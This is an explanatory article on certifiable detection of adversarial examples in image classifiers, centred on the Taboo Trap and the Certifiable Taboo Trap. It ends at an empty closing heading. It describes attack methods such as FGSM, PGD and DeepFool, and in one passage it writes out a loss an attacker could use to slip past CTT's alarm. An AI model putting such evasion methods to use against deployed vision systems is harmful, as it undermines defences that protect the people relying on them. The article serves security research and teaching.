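# Ross Anderson and the certifiable detection of adversarial examples

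## How forbidden activations reveal a manipulated input

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was a security engineer whose last large technical subject was how people can fool machine-learning systems. He became Professor of Security Engineering at Cambridge in 2003 and from 2021 divided his time between Cambridge and the University of Edinburgh. Beresford (2024), the head of his Cambridge department, announced that he died at home on 28 March 2024, aged 67. According to Anderson's *Curriculum Vitae*, the engineering company Bosch funded much of the machine-learning research because it wanted robust machine vision. Anderson, Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao and Robert Mullins worked on image classifiers that raise an alarm when given a manipulated picture. In *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), they tried to attach a mathematical guarantee to the alarm, building on the Taboo Trap,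 a simpler detector from 2018.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it (Anderson's group writes "adversarial sample"). For example, a person still sees a cat in the altered photograph, but the classifier outputs "truck". Researchers define "slightly" by choosing a norm and a perturbation budget ε, and requiring that the original image x and the altered image x̂ satisfy ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one pixel, so ε = 0.02 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 2% of the brightness range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so many small shifts add up.

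Four attacks recur in this literature, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes them all in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget.
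- DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as locally flat and pushes the image towards the nearest one, repeating until the label flips.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem that trades the distance from the original image against success in changing the label.

A defender can try to build a robust classifier, which labels an altered image correctly, or a detector, which may refuse to label it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that the two tasks are in one sense almost equally hard. He counts a detector as robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Suppose we have such a detector and an image within ε/2 of a clean original. If the detector rejects the image, we can search the ball of radius ε/2 around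 it for any image the detector accepts, and use that image's label. The search must succeed, because the ball contains the clean original. Any image it finds lies within ε of the original, so the label is right. This gives a classifier robust at ε/2, though the search is far too slow to run in practice. Tramèr used the theorem to check the plausibility of results for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than anyone knew how to build.

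### From profile to alarm

The Taboo Trap grew out of the same Cambridge group's observation that adversarial examples transfer less well between networks that store their activations as low-precision integers. (An activation is the number that one unit in the network outputs for a given input.) In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2018) offered the intuitive explanation that an attacker must drive some activations unusually high to change the label, and a cap on their size makes this harder. Most earlier detectors learned how a network normally behaves and looked for departures from it. The Cambridge group instead retrained the network so that its normal behaviour stays within limits the defender has chosen.

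The defender first profiles the network by running every training image through it and recording the highest activation that each image produces in each layer. With N images, this gives N maxima per layer.

The defender then sets a threshold for each layer, T_l, at some percentile of those maxima. If T_l is the 90th percentile, about one training image in ten already exceeds it somewhere in that layer. Any activation above T_l is now taboo. A lower percentile makes the taboo stricter, so retraining has to suppress more of the activations that training images already produce.

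The third step is that retraining. The network learns to classify as usual, but its loss carries an extra term for broken taboos. For a batch of B images the paper gives, in slightly simplified notation,

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{B} f_t(A_n), \qquad f_t(A_n) = \sum_{l}\sum_{x,y,c} f_p(A_{n,l,x,y,c},\,T_l),$$

$$f_p(a,T) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \ge T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

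Here A_n contains all the activations for image n, the inner sum runs over every position and channel of layer l, and λ sets how much violations count relative to classification errors.

Once the network is in use, the detector compares each activation with its layer's threshold and flags the input if even one violates it. This requires no second network or change to the architecture.

The penalty as printed cannot guide training, because it only counts the activations above the threshold. If the threshold is 5 and three activations are 3, 5.1 and 9, the penalty is 2, and it is still 2 if the 9 falls to 8. Gradient descent, the method that trains the network, needs a slope to follow, and this function is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. The networks did learn to keep within their limits, so the code presumably used something else, and the paper's text describes minimising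 the values of over-excited activations. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, uses a penalty that adds up the values above the threshold. In the example, that sum falls from 14.1 to 13.1 when the 9 becomes an 8, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

The printed alarm rule contains a smaller error. It fires when f_t ≥ 0, which is true for every image, including clean ones, because f_t is a count and can't be negative. The surrounding text makes clear that the alarm is meant to fire when there is at least one violation.

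During retraining, accuracy usually recovered within the normal number of epochs (passes through the training data), but the false positive rate, the share of normal images that the detector flags, stayed high for longer. A few more epochs with a small learning rate and a large λ brought it down. Stricter thresholds made the rate harder to reduce and, for a fixed amount of training, also lowered accuracy somewhat. Fine-tuning a trained network worked for a narrower range of training settings than training from scratch, because it tended to reduce the penalty first and destroy classification accuracy in the process.

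### What the alarm caught

The group tested LeNet5, a small network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset; M-CifarNet, a compact network of 1.3 million parameters; and the larger ResNet18. The last two classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet18 also classified CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Retraining changed accuracy little. The false positive rate was about 2% in the 2018 tables, measured on clean MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly, and under 1% in the 2019 revision.

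The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and BIM, an iterated form of FGSM and a close relative of PGD. These are the detection rates from Shumailov and colleagues:

| Attack | LeNet5, MNIST | M-CifarNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 27% | 6% | 16% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.06 | 52% | 12% | 68% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 73% | 30% | 91% | 1% |
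| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 99% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| BIM, ε = 0.07 | 63% | 79% | 94% | 18% |
| DeepFool, 5 iterations | 14% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the alarm caught only 16% of attacked images at ε = 0.04 but nearly all of them at ε = 0.08. Attacks can succeed with perturbations well below 0.08. An FGSM attack at ε = 0.02 cut an ordinary ResNet18 from 94% accuracy to 15%, and the CIFAR-10 budgets Tramèr uses as examples are 4/255 and 8/255, or about 0.016 and 0.031. As a side effect, the taboos made the retrained network somewhat more robust, and it still classified 60% of the altered images correctly at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.04 it classified only 35% correctly, and about half of all attacked images got a wrong label without raising an alarm.

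A very large change does not guarantee detection either. With ε = 1.0, which allows the attack to turn a black pixel white, a quarter of the CIFAR-100 adversarial examples and nearly a fifth of M-CifarNet's still broke no taboo. The authors attribute the differences between networks to capacity, arguing that a network can learn the taboos only if it has capacity to spare beyond what its task needs.

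The trap's most informative failure is against DeepFool. FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, even when less would do, while DeepFool moves the input about as far as the nearest decision boundary and stops. *Sitatapatra* reports that, on an ordinary ResNet18, FGSM at ε = 0.06 produced changes with an average ℓ2 length of 3.71, while DeepFool reduced the network's accuracy to 1% with changes of length 0.16. If the trap works by detecting over-driven activations, an attack that drives the network only just far enough should be the hardest to catch, and the results fit that.

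After five iterations of DeepFool, ResNet18 still labelled 26% of the attacked images correctly. The trap detected 71% of these failed attacks but only 5% of the successful ones, or roughly one DeepFool image in five overall. This odd result counts somewhat in the trap's favour, because it would probably expose someone who sent a long series of such images, even though it would miss most of the successful ones.

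Forbidden activations can include middle values as well as high ones. In one experiment on LeNet5, the group confined the activations of every layer to the ranges 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5, which made the gaps between them forbidden too. Another variant restricted only the first layer. The version with gaps caught 6% of DeepFool examples and 61% of BIM examples, while the first-layer version caught 12% and 92%. A strict form of the percentile rule caught 1% and 94%, but in the main tests the percentile rule had caught 14% and 63% on the same network. Detection rates evidently vary a good deal with the choice of threshold, and perhaps with the training run, so any single figure for the Taboo Trap deserves some caution. The group concluded that a defender could vary the forbidden ranges from copy to copy and keep them secret, like a key.

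The authors mapped which activations in M-CifarNet crossed their thresholds under a heavy FGSM attack. A handful of channels in particular layers triggered nearly all the alarms, and most channels triggered none.

### The price of a better detector

The main argument for the Taboo Trap is that it requires less computation than other detectors. The 2019 revision compares it with two established ones. Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) puts autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce normal images, in front of the classifier. Some of them flag inputs that they reproduce badly, and another, the "reformer", moves the remaining inputs closer to normal images before they reach the classifier. SafetyNet, by Lu and colleagues, replaces the last layers of the classifier and passes the pattern of activations to a support vector machine, a separate statistical classifier.

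MagNet added about 20% to the computation and SafetyNet added 3,622%, so a network with SafetyNet needs about 37 times as much computation to run. The Taboo Trap added a negligible amount, but it detected 14% of DeepFool examples, compared with 100% for MagNet and 82% for SafetyNet. The FGSM part of the comparison used ε = 0.8, which shifts every pixel by four fifths of the brightness range, so it is weak evidence of how well the detectors work against attacks that a person might overlook.

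The authors replied that they were aiming at attacks that take little computation and are made at scale, and that a camera or sensor with a small battery may not be able to run a heavier defence. There is some evidence that real attackers prefer simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. This supports the authors' argument about what attackers do, but it also weakens the evidence for their detector, because its results against FGSM don't show how well it would detect cropped or blurred images.

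MagNet's 100% in the comparison also needs qualifying, because it measures performance against an attacker who ignores the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, had broken MagNet before the first version of *The Taboo Trap* appeared. Without needing the defender's autoencoders, they trained 32 of their own, searched for images that fooled the classifier and evaded all 32 at once, and then sent those images to the real system. At least 99% of the images succeeded on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with changes only moderately larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. Earlier that year, the same two researchers had bypassed ten other detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

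The Taboo Trap's own figures come with the same condition, because FGSM, BIM and DeepFool are designed only to change the label. An attacker who knew the thresholds could add a term to the attack that keeps every activation below its limit, much as Carlini and Wagner did for MagNet's detectors. The experiments don't show how often this would succeed. The 2018 method also doesn't link its thresholds to a perturbation budget. Each T_l is a percentile of the activations produced by the training images, so it doesn't indicate which ε the alarm will catch. The 2020 paper set out to supply that link by calculating the threshold.

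## What the certifiable version guarantees

The Cambridge group presented *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, in 2020. The new detector, the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT), replaces percentiles with two calculated ranges for each activation it monitors. The first is the range the activation can cover on normal images, and the second is the range it can cover when an attacker may change every input by up to ε. The defender sets the threshold T by comparing the two ranges.

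Testing a network against known attacks can't replace this kind of calculation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on a handwritten eight for 200 steps, with ten random restarts and a budget of 0.1. The network still labelled the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network label the eight as a two. A certificate has to cover every change within the budget, including those that no known attack would find.

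### Bounds on a single activation

The calculation behind CTT is interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest value each activation can take when the inputs lie in given ranges. Consider a unit that adds up its inputs with weights w, adds a constant b, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Gowal and colleagues do this for a whole layer at once, using the midpoint μ and half-width r of each input's range:

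$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r, \qquad \text{range before ReLU} = [\mu' - r',\ \mu' + r'].$$

Here |W| is the matrix of weights with the minus signs removed. A minus sign swaps the two ends of an interval but doesn't change its width. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to the two ends. The resulting ranges become the input ranges for the next layer, and so on through the network. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

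For example, the unit ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has natural bounds [0, 2] if both inputs run from 0 to 1 on normal data. Each input has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5, so 2x₁ − x₂ has midpoint 2(0.5) − 0.5 = 0.5 and half-width 2(0.5) + 0.5 = 1.5. It therefore runs from −1 to 2, and ReLU raises the lower bound to 0.

If an attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.1, the inputs can run from −0.1 to 1.1. The half-width of the sum grows to 3(0.6) = 1.8, so the sum runs from −1.3 to 2.3. After ReLU, the adversarial bounds (the bounds under attack) are [0, 2.3]. For any unit in the first layer, the perturbation moves both ends of the range before ReLU outwards by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

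The calculated range always contains every value the unit can produce, but it may be much too wide, because the method treats the inputs to each layer as independent. Suppose two units both output the value of the same pixel, x, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval bound propagation ignores that the two values are equal. If x runs from 0 to 1, it gives the last unit a range of [0, 1] after ReLU.

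### Two places for the threshold

Write L₀ and U₀ for the natural lower and upper bounds of an activation, and L_ε and U_ε for its adversarial bounds. The CTT paper makes a separate claim for each of two placements of T:

| Placement | Condition | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | U₀ ≤ T < U_ε | Everything the detector flags is adversarial |
| Strict | U₀ ≤ T < L_ε | The detector also flags every adversarial example of size ε |

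The loose claim is easy to prove. If a normal input stays within the profiled range, its activation can't exceed U₀, so it can't exceed T either. Any input whose activation exceeds T must therefore be outside the range. This is a guarantee against false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular attack. The proof doesn't need the condition T < U_ε, which leaves room for a perturbation of size ε to cross the threshold.

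In the example, any T from 2 up to 2.3 works, so let T = 2.1. An attacker who moves the inputs from (1, 0) to (1.1, −0.1) raises the activation from 2 to 2.3 and sets off the alarm. But moving them from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), an equally large change, only raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, which does not set off the alarm. The calculated upper bound can also exceed T even if the activation never does. For the unit that subtracts a pixel from itself, the calculated upper bound rises from 1 to 1.1 when ε = 0.1. A threshold of 1.05 meets the loose condition, but the unit always outputs zero and so never sets off the alarm.

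The strict claim is also valid as an if-then statement. The real activation can't fall below L_ε, so if T is below L_ε, every altered input crosses the threshold. But this condition can't hold under the usual definition of a perturbation budget. In the example, T would have to be at least 2 and also less than 0. The paper doesn't raise this objection, but it follows directly from the interval arithmetic.

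Choosing other weights doesn't help, because giving the attacker more freedom widens every input range, and a wider input range can never raise the lower bound of the output. So L_ε ≤ L₀ ≤ U₀, and a threshold below L_ε is also below every activation that clean images can produce, which means the alarm would sound for every clean image. Calculating the adversarial bounds around one image at a time makes no difference, because the interval around an image includes the image itself, whose activation is at most U₀.

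Defining "size ε" more strictly does not solve the problem. Requiring the largest change to any pixel to be exactly ε rules out the unchanged image, but moving the inputs from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) meets this requirement and gives an activation of only 0.7, well inside the natural range. Interval bound propagation can't use the distinction anyway, since the smallest box that contains every change of exactly ε around an image also contains the image. Requiring every pixel to change by exactly ε, as FGSM does, also fails, as the move to (0.6, 0.4) shows.

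On a more generous reading, the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises this unit. The whole range before ReLU then shifts up, from [−1, 2] to [−0.7, 2.3]. The two ranges separate only if the shift exceeds the width of the natural range. That requires 3ε > 3, so ε would have to exceed the entire brightness range. In general, ε must exceed the average width of the input ranges, weighted by the absolute weights. This could happen for a unit that depends only on pixels that hardly vary, such as the black corners of MNIST images, but an attacker could leave those pixels alone.

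The claim holds if an adversarial example of size ε is defined as one that pushes every input to the unit at least ε beyond its normal range, in the direction that raises the activation. Then x₁ is at least 1.1, x₂ is at most −0.1, the activation is at least 2.3, and T = 2.1 catches every such example. But this definition covers only a tiny part of what researchers normally mean by an attack with budget ε, and it excludes every altered image whose pixels stay within their normal ranges.

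Monitoring more units doesn't solve the problem. If each pixel of an altered image lies within its profiled range, every activation in the network lies within its natural bounds, and no threshold at or above those bounds will detect the image.

### The three versions and their training

CTT comes in three versions: lite, loose and strict. All of them begin with a random mask that selects some of the network's units, and only the selected units can trigger the alarm. (The mask also makes one copy of the network differ from another, like a key.) The detection loss then penalises a selected unit when a clean training image drives it above T. With M for the set of selected units and a_i for the activation of unit i,

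$$L_{\text{detect}} = \sum_{i \in M} \max(0,\ a_i - T).$$

CTT-lite adds only one term to the ordinary classification loss. This term trains the network to keep its activations on clean images below a limit, as the original Taboo Trap does. The loss does not depend on ε, so CTT-lite offers no certificate for a particular perturbation budget.

The other two versions each use a certification loss, which is the positive part of T minus a calculated bound:

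$$L_{\text{loose}} = \sum_{i \in M} \max(0,\ T - U_{i,\varepsilon}), \qquad L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{i \in M} \max(0,\ T - L_{i,\varepsilon}).$$

CTT-loose is thus meant to raise each unit's adversarial upper bound above T, and CTT-strict to do the same for the lower bound. The formulas printed in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* seem to have the bound and T the wrong way round. Taken literally, they would penalise the network whenever a bound rose above T, which is the intended result. The paper's description in words gives the order shown here.

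CTT's training needs no adversarial examples. For each batch, an ordinary pass through the network gives the classification errors and the clean activations. CTT-loose and CTT-strict also need the interval calculation to get the bounds. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the combined loss. Adversarial training, by contrast, must run an attack such as PGD on each batch, which takes many extra passes and makes the result depend on the attack used.

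The proofs apply only to units that meet the conditions on T, and training encourages units to meet them but doesn't ensure that they do. Even when the total loss is small, any unit that contributes to it misses its condition. After training, the defender can check each selected unit by calculating its bounds and comparing them with T. Zero loss on clean training images shows only that those images stay below T, whereas the guarantee against false alarms requires T to be at or above U₀, which covers every input in the profiled range.

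Training can also satisfy CTT-loose's certification loss without making attacks any easier to detect. For example, suppose the result of the unit that subtracts a pixel from itself is multiplied by k, with T = 1 and ε = 0.1. When k = 0.9, the adversarial upper bound is 0.99, so the loss is 0.01. Raising k to 0.95 lifts the bound to 1.045 and reduces the loss to zero, but only by making the calculated bound looser in absolute terms. The unit still outputs zero for every image.

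Gowal and colleagues train networks with a loss that pushes down an upper bound on worst-case error, computed from interval bounds. Slack in the bound makes this loss worse, and they found that networks trained this way adapt until the bounds are tight. CTT-loose instead pushes an upper bound up, so its loss rewards slack rather than discouraging it. Whether real CTT networks exploit this is an empirical question.

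CTT-strict doesn't have this weakness, because raising a lower bound raises the smallest activation an attacker can cause. Instead, its certification loss conflicts with the detection loss. For example, if training adds 4 to the sum in the worked example, the unit becomes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 4), with adversarial bounds of [2.7, 6.3]. With T = 2.1, the strict certification loss is zero, but the natural bounds are now [3, 6], so every clean image sets off the alarm. Both losses can be zero only if the unit outputs exactly T on every clean image, so training has to trade one off against the other. The resulting detector may still be useful, since many attacks push activations up, but how useful has to be measured.

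### The assumption about normal images

Both claims depend on test images staying inside the range profiled on the training data. The authors assume that the training and test data have the same distribution, and call this assumption reasonable. But two samples from the same distribution can have different ranges. If we record the highest value of an activation over N images and then draw one more image from the same source, the chance that the new image exceeds that maximum can be as high as 1/(N + 1). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is about 0.002%. But if the detector monitors 1,000 units, the chance that at least one of them exceeds its maximum could be as high as 2%. The true figure may be lower, because units often peak on the same images, or higher, because training suppresses activations on the training images in particular.

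The defender could instead profile the pixels and calculate everything else from their ranges. Across 50,000 varied photographs, nearly every pixel will be close to fully dark in one image and fully bright in another, so its range will be almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. New photographs will then almost never leave the profiled range, but neither will an attacker's images, because an image file can't store a brightness of 1.1 or −0.1, the values that took the activation to 2.3 in the worked example. If T is at or above the natural upper bound for all valid images, no valid image, manipulated or not, can set off the alarm.

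The defender therefore has to choose how wide to make the profile. A wide profile makes the guarantee against false alarms safe but leaves little or nothing for the alarm to catch. Narrowing it lets the alarm work but makes it more likely that an innocent image will break the assumption. A photograph with unusual glare, or one from a new type of camera, might exceed T without anyone having tampered with it, so "adversarial" in the loose claim means "outside the profiled range".

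### How other certificates avoid the contradiction

Most certificates in this field concern the label of a single image. Gowal and colleagues calculate bounds on the network's class scores when each pixel may vary by up to ε from its value in that image. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, no such change can alter the label. This condition is hard to meet, but some networks meet it for some images.

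Networks needed careful training to meet the guarantee. Gowal and colleagues started with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, while shifting weight from ordinary accuracy to the worst case. Their verified error rate is the share of test images for which they couldn't show that the network resists every change within the budget ε. It was 2.23% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 but 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, so on CIFAR-10 the guarantee covered about a third of the images. For a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the rate was 93.87% even at ε = 1/255.

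A certificate of this kind doesn't show whether someone has manipulated the image. *Position* (2025), a critique of how people interpret robustness certificates, points out that an attacked image can have a certificate too. The certified distance may run from an adversarial example back to a clean image, and the certificate doesn't guarantee that the predicted label is correct. CTT was therefore meant to provide something that ordinary certificates don't.

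*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* combines the two aims by adding an "abstain" output to the classifier and training the classifier and detector together. The natural guarantee for such a system is that it either correctly labels every altered version of an image within the budget or abstains. Unchanged images and images with harmless changes meet this condition by getting the correct label. The strict version of CTT allows neither case because it requires an alarm for every altered image, whatever label the network gives it.

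## How well it detects, and what later work found

The Cambridge group tested CTT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the MNIST digits. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, counted how many altered images the alarm caught, and measured the false positive rate on clean test images.

On MNIST, CTT-loose and CTT-strict flagged every FGSM, BIM and PGD image in the main table of *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*. They also flagged more than 90% of the Carlini–Wagner images, with false positive rates of 1.6% and 1.1%. The FashionMNIST results were mixed, and CIFAR-10 was much harder. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, reprint some of the CIFAR-10 figures to compare CTT with a newer detector:

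| CIFAR-10 images | CTT-loose flagged | CTT-strict flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 96% | 96% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 94% | 93% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 24% | 17% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 70% | 50% |
| Clean test images | 6.4% | 3.0% |

CTT detected FGSM attacks far better than the original Taboo Trap, which caught at most 4% of them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02. But CTT did much worse against attacks that take many small steps. CTT-strict caught only 10.9% of BIM images at ε = 0.01. The original trap had similar trouble with DeepFool.

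The table also shows that CTT-loose caught 20 percentage points more of the PGD images at ε = 0.02 than CTT-strict did, but raised false alarms on more than twice as many clean images.

### The guarantee and the measurements

CTT-loose had a false positive rate of 6.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images, or about 640 of the 10,000 in the standard test set. The rate would have been zero if the loose guarantee had held on these images. Some of them evidently pushed activations above T, either because they fell outside the profiled range or because training had not brought the monitored units below T.

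False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is an attack, and the detector catches half of the attacks and flags 3% of clean images, about 98% of its alarms will be false. This contradicts the loose claim that everything the detector flags is adversarial.

CTT-strict's certificate doesn't explain the detection rates in the table either, so they are only experimental results. The group trained CTT-strict on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.0001, and the attacks it missed were 100 to 200 times larger. If the certificate covers attacks of at least the training size, these misses contradict it. If it covers only attacks up to that size, it covers almost nothing, because a change of 0.0001 is too small to save in an ordinary 8-bit image, where neighbouring brightness levels are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart.

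### What slipped through

Under PGD at ε = 0.02, the CTT-strict network classified none of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The alarm flagged 49.9% of them, and the rest got a wrong label without warning.

Smaller attacks may do even better. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can use only 0.01, and at that size CTT-strict caught 17% of PGD images. The smaller change fools the classifier only slightly less often. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that got only 23.4% of images right under PGD at ε = 0.01. If a CTT network is about as fragile, and the alarm catches successful and failed attacks equally often, roughly 64% of attacked images would be misclassified without being detected.

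The CTT paper compares its detector with robust classifiers, including PCL, a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. PCL gives each class a centre in the network's hidden layers, pulls training images towards the centre of their class and pushes the centres apart. The CTT paper lists PCL's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 as 48.5%, which seems to be a copying error. In Mustafa and colleagues' table, 48.5% is the result for standard adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, and the best version of PCL scores 58.5%.

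On these figures, CTT-strict let through about as many wrong labels as adversarial training did (50.1% against 51.5%), and more than PCL (41.5%). The robust classifiers labelled the remaining images correctly, whereas CTT-strict only raised an alarm.

PCL's figure did not survive a better attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into one test called AutoAttack:

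- two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size;
- one looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- one searches at random and needs only the network's output scores.

A network passes the test on an image only if all four attacks fail. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PCL's accuracy fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%, while the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

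The other baselines are weak. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of two of them, an early form of adversarial training and a method that penalises steep gradients, fell below 9% under PGD at ε = 0.02. A third, which trains several networks to differ in their predictions, kept 30.4%, but Croce and Hein didn't include it. The only meaningful comparison left is therefore with Madry and colleagues' method, whose rate of silent errors is about the same as CTT-strict's.

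### Attacks aimed at the detector

All of this describes attackers who ignore the alarm. An adaptive attack is one that aims to evade the defence as well as fool the classifier, and the CTT preprint reports no test of this kind. Designing one would not be hard, because the detection loss that trains CTT also measures how far an image is from passing unnoticed. An attacker could look for the altered image x̂ within the budget that maximises

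$$L_{\text{class}}(\hat{x}) - \mu \sum_{i \in M} \max(0,\ a_i(\hat{x}) - T),$$

where μ sets how much weight to give to silence. The penalty has a usable slope whenever a monitored unit exceeds T, so ordinary gradient methods apply. An attacker who didn't know which units the defender monitors could restrain all of them, although this would leave less freedom to change the label. The measured detection rates are thus upper limits on how well CTT would do against the best attack of the same size.

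A defence can survive an adaptive attack simply because the attack is weak. Mustafa and colleagues tried one on PCL that targeted both parts of its training loss, and accuracy barely changed. They also ran the usual checks for defences that merely hide the gradients attackers rely on, and PCL passed. Croce and Hein then broke PCL with AutoAttack, using fixed settings they had not adapted to it. They tested AutoAttack on 49 networks, most from recent defence papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and by more than ten percentage points for 13.

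### Checking detection claims against classifiers

Tramèr's theorem, by which a detector robust at ε implies a slow classifier robust at ε/2, gives another way to judge the CTT figures. To apply it to published results, Tramèr uses a simple bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \ \ge\ 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - \text{clean error}.$$

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks the detector misses, and clean error is the share of unaltered images the classifier gets wrong. The bound is pessimistic because it double-counts any image that falls into two of these groups.

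Miller and colleagues reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to at least 75% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of size 2.9. This implies that a classifier could reach 75% accuracy against attacks of size 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. It is more likely that the tests missed attacks that would defeat the detector than that it was an unannounced breakthrough.

CTT's figures pass this check. On MNIST, CTT-strict caught all the PGD images at ε = 0.2 with 1.1% false positives. Assuming a clean error of about 1%, the bound implies a classifier with about 98% robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. Gowal and colleagues had already verified 97.77% at that ε, so the claim is believable but adds little to what classifiers could already do.

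On CIFAR-10, the PGD result at ε = 0.02 implies a classifier with an accuracy of at least 46.9% minus the clean error at ε = 0.01. Tramèr lists existing classifiers with 85% at 2/255 (about 0.008) and 79% at 4/255 (about 0.016). The BIM result at ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 7.9% minus the clean error, which implies almost nothing. The FGSM result alone would suggest a much stronger detector, with a bound of 93.4% minus the clean error, but the PGD result shows that FGSM is far from the worst case.

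Passing the check doesn't confirm the figures, because Tramèr's bound is calculated as if the attacks the developers chose were the strongest possible. It does suggest that CTT is unlike the detectors whose claims were implausibly strong. CTT's own results show that it is weak against iterated attacks.

### Certifying that attacks are caught

The theorem also works in reverse, so we can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for attacks of size ε. The detector classifies the incoming image, searches everything within ε/2 of it, and rejects it if any neighbour gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance ε and gets a wrong label. The point halfway between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is robust around the original, so the search around the altered image finds a different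 label and the detector rejects the image. The drawback is that the detector also rejects clean images within ε/2 of a class boundary.

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami and colleagues achieved nearly the same protection without the slow search. Their certificate covers 37% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Tramèr compares this with a certified classifier that covered 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the detector covered 32% at 16/255 and the classifier 33% at 8/255. The option to reject therefore gives similar coverage against attacks about twice as large, as the theorem predicts. CrossCert, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), brought certified detection to patch attacks by cross-checking predictions. In a patch attack, the attacker can change one small region of the image as much as they like.

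Zhang and colleagues reverse CTT's loose guarantee: their detector is supposed to catch every successful attack within the budget, while possibly rejecting clean images.

The guarantee rests on the classifier's margin, q, which is the gap between its highest class score and the next highest. It also uses the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the scores can move per unit of change in the input, here measured in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose an attack δ changes the label from "cat" to "truck". "Cat" led "truck" by at least q(x) on the clean image, and "truck" leads "cat" by at least q(x̂) on the altered one, so the difference between the two scores has swung by at least q(x) + q(x̂). The most economical way to do this is to lower one score and raise the other by equal amounts, which moves the scores a distance of (q(x) + q(x̂))/√2. Since they can't move further than L‖δ‖,

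$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert - q(x).$$

The defender can't compute q(x) without the clean image, but q(x) is never negative, so flagging every input with a margin of √2·Lε or less catches every successful attack within ε. If L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the detector flags every image with a margin up to about 0.42, including clean images that are hard to classify.

The method works on networks designed so that L is small and known. Zhang and colleagues applied it to SortNet, a network with L = 1, and caught every attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.3 with 31.5% false positives. They report 59.0% false positives for a baseline that flags images whose certified radius is below ε. But the certified radius is q/(√2·L), so the baseline's rule is algebraically the same as theirs. The improvement must therefore come from some difference in how they calculated the two results, not from the inequality.

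### What happens on ordinary networks

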